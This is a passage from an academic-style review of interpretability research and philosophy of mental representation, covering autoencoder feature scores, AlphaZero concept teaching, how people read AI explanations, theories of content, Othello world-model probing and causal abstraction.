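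In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual interpretability scores depend on the model having learned anything. They compared Pythia language models, with between 70 million and about 7 billion parameters, to versions in which they replaced the learned weights with random numbers of similar size, sometimes keeping the learned vectors for individual tokens. As a control, they also gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so that nothing marked two occurrences as the same token.

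They trained autoencoders on all of these, sampled 100 features from each, and had a language model write and score the descriptions. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control did about as well as guessing. In the smallest models, the trained versions scored clearly higher. The trained and randomised models were also closer to each other in reconstruction accuracy than either was to the control.

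A random network still produces different activity for different words, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to only one word, and "responds to this word" is then an accurate description. Heap and colleagues found signs of this when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the activity became more spread out in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In the randomised models, features tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens.

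The experiment therefore shows that a high score for a description is poor evidence of a learned concept, since a feature for a single word also gets a high score. Trained models may still have abstract features. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing trained models with randomised ones and directly measuring how abstract a feature is. These results make it reasonable to treat a feature's label as a guess that an experiment on the output can support or refute.

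### Concepts that people lack

Even a perfect method for matching features to human concepts would fail for a feature that matches none. If a network recognises sweaters by a texture that nobody has a word for, an explanation in human concepts has to leave the texture out or call it by the name of something similar. Concept activation vectors would miss it, because the user has to supply examples of the concept. Network dissection would at best give it the closest label on its list. Räz compares this to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's objection that the best explanation in a bad lot may still be false.

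The set of human concepts changes over time, however. Freiesleben notes that SMARTPHONE was not a human concept a hundred years ago, and now every child learns it. If people could learn a machine's concepts, explanations could use them too. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether four of the world's best chess players could learn AlphaZero's concepts.

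In a study of AlphaZero, researchers defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that contains nothing irrelevant and can help another player, human or machine, with a task. They assumed that AlphaZero's network represents each concept as a direction in its activations. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations and following the most promising. To find the directions, the researchers compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected, and searched for a direction that scored higher at each step of the preferred line than in the rejected ones, using as few units as possible. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the comparison.

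In one late layer of AlphaZero's network, the states for positions from its own games spanned 8,269 dimensions, compared with 7,857 for positions from grandmasters' games. The raw positions spanned almost the same number of dimensions in both sets (728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for grandmasters'). This suggests that AlphaZero's games involve patterns that human games do not, though people might understand some of those patterns and just never reach the positions where they occur.

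To concentrate on advanced ideas, the researchers chose positions on which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the candidate concepts in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. It learned more from them than from random positions out of AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
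- **Novelty.** They checked whether the patterns in AlphaZero's games could reconstruct a concept's direction more accurately than the patterns in human games. This removed a further 27.1% of those that remained.

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

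All four improved their scores, from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together, they solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That seems too small, since 13 whole-number changes with this pattern have a standard error of at least 0.3 by the usual formula. With that larger error, the gain would still be statistically significant, but much less certain.

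A bigger problem is that the study had no comparison group. The researchers had checked that the earlier version of AlphaZero learned more from a concept's own positions than from random ones, but no grandmaster studied random positions. So the players may have learned particular concepts, or they may have learned to expect the kind of move that AlphaZero tends to play. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, though they think it less likely with players who constantly look for unusual ideas. They call the study a proof of concept.

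In one of their puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn advance weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would have left White losing. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the training and two of four afterwards.

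The study supports the reply that human concepts can grow, but only for concepts that the researchers had selected as teachable, and for exceptionally able learners. They discarded 97.6% of the candidates, but a candidate could fail because it applied to a single position, so not all of these were beyond human understanding. Nobody tested how many of the others a person could learn.

The grandmasters also learned from examples, not from a description. Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what the puzzles for a concept have in common, and they suspect that a truly new concept may need a new word. On Räz's account, a grandmaster who reliably found such moves would have at least part of the concept. But that grandmaster might be unable to explain why AlphaZero had moved the bishop, except by showing more puzzles.

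## Whether people need explanations in terms of concepts and beliefs

The grandmasters could study AlphaZero's moves at length, but most people who receive an explanation of a machine's behaviour get a sentence or a picture, and have to work out from that what the machine will do next. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Alon Jacovi and colleagues argue that people make sense of a machine with the categories they use to understand one another, and that if an explanation leaves out one of these categories, the listener is likely to make something up to fill the gap.

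### What listeners fill in

The categories come from research on how people explain human behaviour. The most important is the actor's internal representation, which is how the actor takes the world to be, correctly or not. People also look for what caused the representation, and for external causes, which affect the outcome without affecting the representation. They understand each by contrasting it with a case in which it was different.

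The main example is a self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris covers the camera, so the software misreads a 20 km/h sign as a 50 km/h sign, and the car drives at 50. It then hits a bump that nobody could have seen, loses its steering and crashes. The internal representation is that the limit is 50 and that the car should stay within the limit. The sign, the camera and the debris cause this representation. The bump is an external cause, because the car would have misread the sign with or without it. The contrast can be imaginary (with a clean camera, the car would have read the sign correctly) or real (last week, with a clean camera, the car drove down the same road at 20 and did not crash).

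Someone who heard about the misreading but not the debris might conclude that the software can't tell a 2 from a 5, and expect it to misread every such sign. Someone who heard only about the debris might think the car speeds up whenever it can't see.

Jacovi and colleagues think all the common explanation methods leave something out. If an explanation highlights "Mexican" in a positive restaurant review, the reader can't tell whether changing the word to "Indian" or to "fish" would matter, which is the same gap left by the saliency map of the red sports car. Another method cites a training picture that influenced the decision. If the program labels a cat "carnivore" and cites a picture of a tiger, the reader will look for what the two animals share. But if it wrongly labels a lion "non-carnivore" and cites the same picture, the reader may look for how the lion and tiger differ.

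Explanations that name a concept have the opposite gap, since they give the representation but not its cause. Even an explanation that names the right concept can therefore mislead. If a network classifies a picture of a cat as "carnivore" and the explanation is the concept of whiskers, the reader will assume that the cat's whiskers were responsible. But long grass in the picture may have triggered the concept instead, in which case the network could also classify a cow in a meadow as a carnivore.

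On this account, an explanation succeeds if it gives the listener a coherent picture of the machine, one that the machine's later behaviour does not contradict. It need not be completely accurate. Jacovi and colleagues doubt that an explanation can be both readable and entirely faithful to a network, and they point out that people accept one another's explanations without proof. They recommend letting people question the machine, because a listener who finds a contradiction can then revise the picture and ask again.

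The value of coherence depends on how thoroughly people have looked for contradictions. If every test picture with long grass also contains a cat, no test result will contradict a reader who thinks the model recognises cats by their whiskers, even if it relies on the grass. Jacovi and colleagues accept this and leave it to society or regulators to decide how much checking is enough.

Jacovi and colleagues did not test their proposal on users. There is good evidence for its starting point, that people readily attribute inner states to nonhuman things. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that people attributed human-like behaviour to simple moving shapes. Ehsan and colleagues found in 2021 that both computer science students and laypeople attributed human-like thinking to an AI, even when its explanations gave no reasons for its decisions. The effect was stronger when the explanations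 were in ordinary language. But these studies don't show that listeners fill the gaps Jacovi and colleagues describe, or that filling them causes the predicted errors.

### An experiment on how people read explanations

In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) proposed and tested the theory that people expect an AI to decide as they would. In their theory, people compare the explanation they see with the one they would have given, and revise that expectation to the extent that the two differ.

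Participants saw 89 pictures and predicted which of two labels an image classifier had chosen for each. One of the two labels was always correct, and the classifier had chosen it for 30 pictures and the other label for 59. A control group of 41 people saw only the pictures, while another 46 people also saw saliency maps. In a separate experiment, other people marked the regions they considered important for a label. After exclusions, 65 people had marked regions for the correct labels and 72 for the alternatives.

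Yang and colleagues combined these data using Bayes' rule. Let $x$ be the picture, $e$ the saliency map and $c$ a label. The probability that a person predicts $c$ is

$$P(c\mid e,x)=\frac{p(e\mid c,x)\,P(c\mid x)}{\sum_{c'}p(e\mid c',x)\,P(c'\mid x)},\qquad p(e\mid c,x)=\lambda\exp\left(-\lambda(1-s_c)\right)$$

Here $P(c\mid x)$ is the share of the control group that chose $c$, and $s_c$ is the similarity between the saliency map and the average region that people marked for $c$. $\lambda$ sets how quickly the map's influence falls as $s_c$ decreases, and is the only parameter the researchers fitted to the answers.

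One picture had the labels "toaster" and "quill". Suppose that 70% of the control group chose "toaster", that the map's similarity to people's drawings was 0.3 for "toaster" and 0.8 for "quill", and that $\lambda$ was 4. The two likelihoods are then proportional to exp(−2.8) = 0.061 and exp(−0.8) = 0.449. The predicted share for "toaster" is 0.7 × 0.061 / (0.7 × 0.061 + 0.3 × 0.449), or about 24%. Most people who saw the map would choose "quill" because it highlights what they would have highlighted for a quill.

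The control group chose the correct label 73% of the time, as we would expect if they found the pictures easy and assumed that the classifier did too. Saliency maps made people's predictions 14 percentage points more accurate for pictures the classifier got wrong, and about 3 points less accurate for pictures it got right. The average gain was 8 points, but the maps made predictions worse for 33 of the 89 pictures.

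The theory's predictions correlated strongly with people's answers (0.86). Some of this correlation comes from the control group's answers, which are part of the formula. The theory still predicted better than those answers alone, by a modest but statistically significant margin. It also did better than a version that compared maps pixel by pixel. The drawings may overstate how much people agree, because the researchers excluded people whose drawings were too far from the average. This removed 95 of the 160 people who drew regions for the correct labels.

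The practical benefit was limited. Since the control group chose the correct label for 73% of the pictures, it predicted at most about 41% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding 14 points brings that to at most 55%, while guessing would give 50%. The share of mistakes was also unusually high. If the gains and losses stayed the same, the maps would make people's predictions less accurate on average for any classifier that was right more than about 82% of the time.

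The experiment supports the view that people fill gaps in an explanation from their own case. It does not show that they need concepts, because the explanations were highlighted regions and participants only had to choose a label. The chess study came closer to testing whether people can use a machine's concepts, but it had no comparison group. It is also unclear how much users notice the quality of an explanation. According to Jacovi and colleagues, studies found that users' trust often depended more on how an explanation was presented and how accurate the model was than on whether the explanation matched the model.

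### Zerilli on treating a machine as if it had beliefs

Someone denied parole may want to know whether the decision was justified, as well as what the machine will do next. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires is often enough to judge whether a decision was justified, even if it does not describe the machine's inner workings. The person judging also needs to know the standards for a good decision, such as those of fair sentencing, and Zerilli does not claim that the explanation itself makes a decision justified.

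His argument relies on Dennett's distinction between three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one works from the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up. From the design stance, one works from what its parts are for, as with a diagram of a chainsaw. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, a chess computer's next move is very hard to predict from its circuits, but much easier to predict by assuming that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and working out which moves would be best.

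Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts well and in detail counts as having beliefs and desires. For Zerilli's purposes, it doesn't matter whether those beliefs correspond to separate states inside the machine. Fodor differs mainly on this point, since he holds that a belief requires an inner representation that helps cause behaviour.

Zerilli argues that an explanation should have the structure of beliefs and desires, or something close to it, which keeps it short. It should also track the machine's behaviour closely enough that someone who knows the explanation can predict outputs much better than chance. He notes that people already accept such explanations from one another. For example, when a council bans tall buildings, residents want to know which considerations persuaded the majority and don't ask for scans of the councillors' brains.

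Zerilli's example is a neural network that uses 80 facts about a prisoner to estimate the risk of reoffending. Suppose it has in effect learned that offenders over 21 whose offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness are high-risk, that people with many previous offences are high-risk, and that people who behaved well are low-risk. Anyone who knows these "beliefs" can predict that it will rate a well-behaved 18-year-old first offender whose offence scores 7 as low-risk. If it had instead learned to associate Hispanic heritage with crime, knowing this would be enough to challenge its decisions in court. The network's "desire" is only to assign accurate risk scores, which Zerilli concedes is fairly trivial.

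He also discusses the network that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, which he calls a very pure case of intentional explanation. On this explanation, the network believes that snow indicates a wolf, so it concludes that a picture with snow in it shows a wolf. The reason is plainly bad, and nobody needs to know anything else about the network to reject it.

But the method that exposed the network only highlighted parts of pictures, and people supplied the word "snow". Jacovi and colleagues warn about this gap between what a method shows and what people take it to mean. The network may have responded to any large white area, in which case it would also call a husky on a white carpet a wolf. Whether it responded to snow or to any white area matters for predicting its next decision, but not for rejecting this one, since neither is a good reason to call something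 a wolf.

The comparison with people also sets a low standard. Zerilli asks that explanations of machines help people predict decisions no worse than the reasons human decision-makers give, and he admits that those reasons may rarely allow anyone to predict what a person will decide. It seems reasonable to demand more of explanations of machines, because a network can easily be run again on a thousand altered applications, which is impossible with a judge.

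Zerilli accepts that people sometimes need a deeper explanation, for example to repair a malfunction. He also discusses a system that found that pneumonia patients with asthma recover better than those without it. The likely reason is that doctors treat them more aggressively, so people could not decide whether to follow the system's advice just from knowing that it "believes" asthma is a good sign.

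### When the inner process matters

On another view, explanations in terms of beliefs are valuable only if something inside the machine makes them true. Grzankowski (2024) argues in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability* that how a system carries out a task matters to whether it understands anything. He was criticising a Microsoft group that had inferred intelligence from GPT-4's answers, but his argument also applies to Zerilli.

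His simplest example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof, fourteen times for 7 × 2. Investigators found that Hans answered correctly only when the questioner knew the answer, because the horse was reading people's unintentional cues. As long as the questioner knew the answer, anyone who assumed that Hans could multiply would have predicted the taps correctly.

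Grzankowski also describes work by Wang and colleagues on GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given a sentence in which John and Mary go to the shops, ending at "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model adds "Mary". Wang and colleagues found a part of the model that appears to list the names, discard any that occur twice and output the one left. Without this finding, one might explain the answer by saying that the model knows who is giving the milk and that people don't usually give things to themselves.

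This example shows that the inner process can matter even by Zerilli's standard. Suppose the sentence were "After John and Mary went to the shops, Mary thanked John, and John gave a bottle of milk to". Each name now occurs more than once, so the three steps give no answer, although a person would still say "Mary". Someone who knows the steps can tell where an explanation in terms of understanding is likely to fail, which they couldn't tell just from knowing that it has worked so far.

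Grzankowski's other example is about two mortgage models that have never approved a Hispanic American applicant. One responds to an odd, financially irrelevant property that happens to correlate perfectly with being Hispanic American. The other represents applicants' ethnicity and uses it to decide. He thinks a bank should shut down both, but that only the second implements bigotry, and that this difference is morally important in itself.

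Zerilli could reply that neither model's decisions are justified, and that one can find this out without looking inside the models. That is correct, but his two conditions could also lead someone to accept that both models believe Hispanic Americans are bad risks. This explanation would be false for the first model, even though it would have predicted every decision so far. Sometimes a further test could reveal the difference: if one can change the odd property while keeping the applicant's ethnicity the same, only the first model should change its answer. But nobody would think to run this test without already suspecting that the property mattered.

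Grzankowski thinks an explanation of a machine can be good without listing every part. If Sam is waving a book, one person might explain this by the state of Sam's brain, and another by saying that Sam wants to swat a fly and believes that a book will do it. Grzankowski thinks both explanations are good and do not compete. He and Zerilli therefore agree that explanations in terms of beliefs are useful, but disagree about what has to be true of the machine before anyone may give them.

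### Whether simplified explanations are only rationalisations

Critics say that many explanation methods produce rationalisations, meaning plausible reasons that were not the real ones. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) examines this objection using LIME, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016 and used to expose the wolf classifier.

To explain why a model refused a loan, LIME makes many altered copies of the application, for instance with a different salary or debt. It runs the model on each copy and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The explanation lists the features that matter most in the formula.

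The formula does not work like the model, and it sometimes gives different answers. Babic and colleagues (2021) concluded that methods of this kind offer only "ersatz understanding". Fleisher accepts both facts but rejects the conclusion, because both are also true of good scientific models. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that molecules do not interact, and its predictions are roughly right only under certain conditions, but students who learn it still come to understand something about gases.

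He argues that LIME's inaccuracies are useful in the same way. They make the explanation simple enough to follow, mark unimportant features by setting their influence to zero, and direct attention to the causes the user cares about.

Suppose a model scores applicants by multiplying their income by their savings, both in thousands. Someone with an income of 40 and savings of 5 scores 200. For applicants with similar figures, the formula 5 × income + 40 × savings − 200 approximates the score well. With an income of 41 and savings of 6, it gives 245, close to the true score of 246. It is much less accurate for an income of 80 and savings of 20, where it gives 1,000 and the true score is 1,600. If the first applicant were given this formula as an explanation, they would be wrong to think that the model adds things up, but right about which features matter and roughly how much a small change would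 help.

Fleisher's defence seems right for cases like this, but it only covers explanations that simplify the causes of a decision, not ones that name the wrong causes. Zerilli considers a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in most data. He says that an explanation citing race would be somewhat misleading, but still valuable if it predicted the scores. On Fleisher's account, an explanation has to contain information about causes, and something is a cause if changing it alone changes the outcome. Changing only a prisoner's race would not change this model's score. The explanation might help a researcher show that the model treats groups unequally, but it would mislead a prisoner about what produced the score.

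Fleisher also holds that people are entitled to the true reasons for how an institution treats them. If a bank says it refused a loan because the applicant's income was too low, the income must have made the difference to the decision. This requirement is stronger than Zerilli's but weaker than requiring an inner representation of income.

### Complaints about inconsistency

Queloz argues in *Beyond Interpretability and Explainability* that users often find systematic thought missing from machines, so some complaints that machines are hard to understand may have little to do with their hidden workings. He means more by "systematic" than Fodor and Pylyshyn did. In his sense, a systematic thinker makes its assumptions explicit, avoids contradictions, has beliefs that support one another, leaves no important gaps, applies general principles to particular cases, and uses no more principles than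 it needs.

A language model can explain an answer, but the explanation may contradict what the model wrote in another conversation. In one of Queloz's examples, Google's Gemini 1.5 could identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. A diagram of the model's inner workings might show why this happens, but the user would still get inconsistent answers.

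The intentional stance is limited because predicting someone's behaviour from their beliefs requires assuming that they will draw at least the obvious conclusions. If a system asserts something in one conversation and denies it in the next, attributing either belief to it will give poor predictions.

Consistency can't replace the other requirements, though. A mortgage model that rejects every Hispanic American applicant is consistent and applies a single, simple principle. Queloz describes something users want in addition to knowing the real reasons for a decision.

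### Whether the machine must have what people attribute to it

People attribute inner states even to moving shapes, so their habit of looking for inner representations in a machine is no evidence that it has them. But the habit could be a reason to build machines that do have them, because an explanation that leads listeners to assume a representation is less likely to mislead them if the machine has that representation and uses it. Concept bottleneck models are designed to ensure this, though it sometimes makes them less accurate.

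But Jacovi and colleagues suggest that one can also prevent the misunderstanding by telling people that a machine has no such inner states and explaining it as one would explain how a plane flies. Zerilli grants that an explanation that doesn't mention beliefs is just as good if it is short and predicts well. An applicant can understand that a formula gave a certain weight to income without supposing that the formula believes anything. None of this evidence shows that people can understand only explanations in terms of beliefs, though they may find those the most natural.

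So the habit alone does not justify requiring representations in the machine. A better reason is that some questions are about inner states. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs to know which facts made the difference, and can often find out by changing the inputs. A bank that wants to know whether its model uses ethnicity, or only a property that has so far correlated with it, needs to know what a state inside the model represents. Finding a state active for Hispanic American applicants would not settle this, because a state that represented the correlated property would have been active for the same people.

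## What makes an internal state of a machine about something

A theory of content is supposed to explain what makes a state in the bank's model represent ethnicity rather than just a property correlated with it. The representational theory of mind needs such a theory but does not include one.

### Four theories of content

Informational theories start from natural signs, such as smoke, which carries information about fire. The philosopher Fred Dretske held in 1981 that a state carries the information that *p* if the probability of *p* is 1 when the state occurs, given certain background conditions. Other theorists require only that the state raise the probability of *p*. If 20% of applicants are Hispanic American, but 95% of the applicants who activate a state are, the state carries information about ethnicity in this weaker sense.

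A state that carries information about one thing also carries information about many others, which is a problem for the informational theory of content. *The Concept of Representation in ML* explains this difficulty, which Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose a state is active for dogs and also, in poor light, for some horses. We want to say that it represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, but it carries more reliable information about "dog, or horse in poor light". If that is its content, it is never wrong. The informational theory alone is therefore too permissive about what a trained network's states represent. Even a network with random weights carries information about its inputs.

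Causal theories hold that a state represents what causes it under the right conditions. In Fodor's version, painted mules can cause a person to think ZEBRA, but only because zebras do. If zebras stopped causing the thought, painted mules would too, but not the other way round, so the concept is about zebras. This suggests a test for the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow. The state represents snow if the network would stop responding to wolves once it ignored snow, but would go on responding to snow without wolves. A standard difficulty is that the dog, the light it reflects and the pattern on the retina form a chain of causes of the same state, and a causal theory needs a way to determine which one the state is about. The chain is longer for a language model, because cats affect it only through people who wrote about cats.

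On teleological theories, a state represents what it has the function of tracking. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of toads, which have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving things. Toads with this state caught more flies, so natural selection gave the state its function. The theory allows for error, because a state can fail to perform its function. The usual counterexample is Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person created by lightning in a swamp. Swampman has no evolutionary history, so on the strict theory his thoughts are about nothing. Nicholas Shea's less strict version allows Swampman's states to acquire content as he learns from success and failure.

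Training a neural network keeps the changes that reduce error, and Goldstein and Levinstein think this is similar enough to natural selection to give the network's states content. On this view, a state's content depends on what the training rewarded. If a random number generator happened to produce the same weights, the network would give the same answers, but its states would initially have no content.

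Use-based theories identify a state's content with the role it plays, especially in inference. For example, they hold that AND means conjunction because a thinker infers A and infers B from "A AND B", and infers "A AND B" from A and B together. These theories suit networks well, since a trained network's states certainly have roles. But one role can fit several contents. The network whose labels for zero and one were swapped still drew every correct conclusion about even numbers.

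### Harding's three criteria

Researchers need a way to identify representations before philosophers agree on one of these theories. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) therefore turns three conditions that many philosophers accept into tests. A pattern of activity represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

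One of her examples concerns BERT, a language model from Google. Suppose BERT judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it took "waltzes" for a verb. The researcher can proceed as follows:

1. **Information.** Train a probe to read a word's part of speech from the activity in one layer, and check that it does better than a suitable control.
2. **Use.** Erase this information from the layer, leave everything else as it was, and see whether the model gets worse at judging sentences. This is ablation.
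3. **Misrepresentation.** Change the state so that it indicates the wrong part of speech, and see whether the model treats the word accordingly. For "waltzes", where the state may already be wrong, change it to "noun" and see whether the model now accepts the sentence.

If the probe finds that a single direction $v$, of length 1, carries the information, a simple way to ablate it is to subtract the part of the activity $x$ that lies along $v$:

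$$x'=x-(x\cdot v)\,v$$

With $x$ = (2, 1) and $v$ = (0.6, 0.8), the product $x\cdot v$ is 2, so the new activity is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along $v$. For the third test, researchers often use activation patching, which copies activity from a run on one input into a run on another. They could take the state for "waltzes" from a sentence in which the model clearly treats it as a noun.

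Freiesleben's conditions for representing a concept correspond to the first two of Harding's criteria. He meant them for representation in the scientific sense, in which the *m* in Newton's law represents mass, and nobody expects *m* to misrepresent anything. Harding's third criterion, misrepresentation, brings the notion closer to the one in philosophy of mind. A representational explanation should cover a system's failures as well as its successes, including cases where a state represents a noun as a verb.

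*Representation in large language models* (2025) raises two objections to the criteria. The first is that they make representation relative to a task, so one can conclude only that a system represents a property *for* judging grammar, for example, which is less general than what people usually want to know. The second is that misrepresentation should not be among the criteria, because a mostly inaccurate representation can still lead to success within a narrow task. The first objection seems fair, though one can respond by testing the same state on several tasks. The second is right that misrepresentation and task failure do not always occur together, but without some standard of error, nothing distinguishes a state that represents dogs from one that represents dogs and badly lit horses.

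*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022), an earlier attempt at tests of this kind, took its criteria from Fodor's 1998 book. It found that the models met several of his conditions for having concepts but failed those about causation.

### The network trained on Othello moves

The best-studied case is a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. One move can therefore change many squares, and which moves are legal depends on the whole board.

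In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. Its input was only a sequence of arbitrary symbols for tiles, such as "F5", with no indication that there was a board. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It had not memorised the games, because a second model, trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

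To find out whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would give an error rate of about 47%. The error rate was at least 20% for linear probes and as low as 1.7% for probes with one extra layer, which can compute more complicated functions.

The list of moves fully determines the board, so a probe that could recover the moves and had learned the rules could compute the board even if the network had not. To check for this, Li and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, where it was wrong about 26% of the time. The trained network had evidently done most of the computation needed to get from the moves to the board.

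*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the discovery to hearing someone call out legal moves in a game, then finding the current position laid out beside them in two kinds of seeds. It would be natural to conclude that the caller relies on the seeds, and one could test this by moving a seed and listening for whether the next call changes.

Li and colleagues did the equivalent by changing the network's activity until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one tile. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. If $N$ moves were legal, they counted as errors any illegal moves among the network's top $N$ predictions and any legal moves missing from them. The change reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. For boards that no legal game could produce, it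 reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

This experiment tests Harding's second and third criteria together. The network's predictions depend on the altered state, which misrepresents the actual board and so leads the network to predict illegal moves. But the misrepresentation is artificial, so a stronger test would use the network's own mistakes. Li and colleagues also trained a version on four-fifths of about 140,000 championship games and tested it on the rest, where its first choice was illegal 5.17% of the time. One could check whether the board decoded by the probe is wrong in those cases, and whether correcting the network's internal state makes the predicted move legal.

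### Black and white, or mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear representation of the board in the network, which had seemed to represent it nonlinearly. They trained linear probes to classify each tile as empty, holding a disc of the current player ("mine") or holding one of the opponent's ("yours"). These probes were up to 99.6% accurate, while linear probes for black, white and empty had reached only 75% on the same network.

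Both results can be true if the network's activity separately encodes whose turn it is and whether a disc belongs to the player to move or to the opponent. A disc is black if it belongs to the player to move on black's turn, or to the opponent on white's turn. These two cases lie at opposite corners of a square, like the tiger and the zebra in Crabbé and van der Schaar's example, so a linear probe can't separate them from the other two. A nonlinear probe can combine the two facts and recover the colour easily.

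Nanda and colleagues could then change the model's internal board by adding a single vector to the activity in each layer. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, they added the MINE direction for that tile. The model then made 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the added vector. When they used the EMPTY direction to erase a disc, it made 0.02 errors per position.

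The state could represent that a disc is black or that it is mine, meaning the current player's. Li and colleagues' more complicated intervention worked almost as well, with 0.12 errors, so by Harding's criteria the network arguably represents both. MINE is preferable because it fits how the network operates. Some of the attention heads, the components that copy information from earlier moves, attend only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's. A network that worked in terms of MINE could read it with a weighted sum. Probes alone would not have settled this, and a researcher who had looked only for the colours people see on the board would have explained the network in the wrong terms.

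The represented board explains only part of the network's predictions. From about the middle of the game, the network often had the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the one where the complete board could be read. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may use shortcuts late in the game, when few tiles are empty and most of those are legal moves. It still uses the board then, since changing the represented board in late positions changed the predictions as expected, with 0.112 errors. The explanation "it predicted F5 because it represented E5 as the opponent's" may therefore be correct for one position and incomplete for another.

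Later work has extended the experiment. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reported that a linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama and Mistral. They recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy and found very similar features across the models. These results mostly concern what the models encode, so they add more evidence on Harding's first criterion than on the other two. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studied Sudoku and found that the network organised its representation around the larger units to which the rules apply, rather than around individual cells. This is another reason not to assume that a network divides the world as people do.

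The vehicle is also hard to locate exactly. Li and colleagues got their best results by editing several layers in a row, because later layers otherwise drew on information the edit had not changed. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) likens the network's activity to scratch paper on which many layers write parts of the board while others are already using it. Controlling the board may require changing several layers, even though it can be read from one.

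### Mapping an algorithm onto a network

The Othello experiments show that a state affects the output in the right way. A fuller explanation would say what the network computes from start to finish, with each inner state as a step. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, say when a network counts as carrying out a given algorithm. Let $L$ be the network and $H$ the algorithm, let $\tau$ translate states of the network into states of the algorithm, and let $\omega$ translate changes to the one into changes to the other. The requirement is that

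$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i))=\mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every permitted change $i$. In words, changing the network, running it and translating the result has to give the same answer as making the corresponding change to the algorithm and running that. The definition of interpretability by Barbiero and colleagues had a similar form, but it compared only what happens for different inputs. Causal abstraction also compares what happens when someone interferes with the steps in between.

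One example is a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. A participant sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm checks whether the first pair matches ($B_1$), checks whether the second pair matches ($B_2$), and answers "yes" if the two results agree.

A slightly simplified version of their network has four inputs, $x_1$ to $x_4$, and four hidden units:

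$$h_1=\max(0,x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\max(0,x_2-x_1),\quad h_3=\max(0,x_3-x_4),\quad h_4=\max(0,x_4-x_3)$$

Let $d_1=h_1+h_2$ and $d_2=h_3+h_4$ be the sizes of the differences within each pair. The output is $y=\max(0,\,|d_1-d_2|-0.99(d_1+d_2))$, and the network answers "yes" if $y$ is 0. In the translation, $B_1$ corresponds to the first two hidden units and $B_2$ to the other two. A pair of units means "match" if both are 0.

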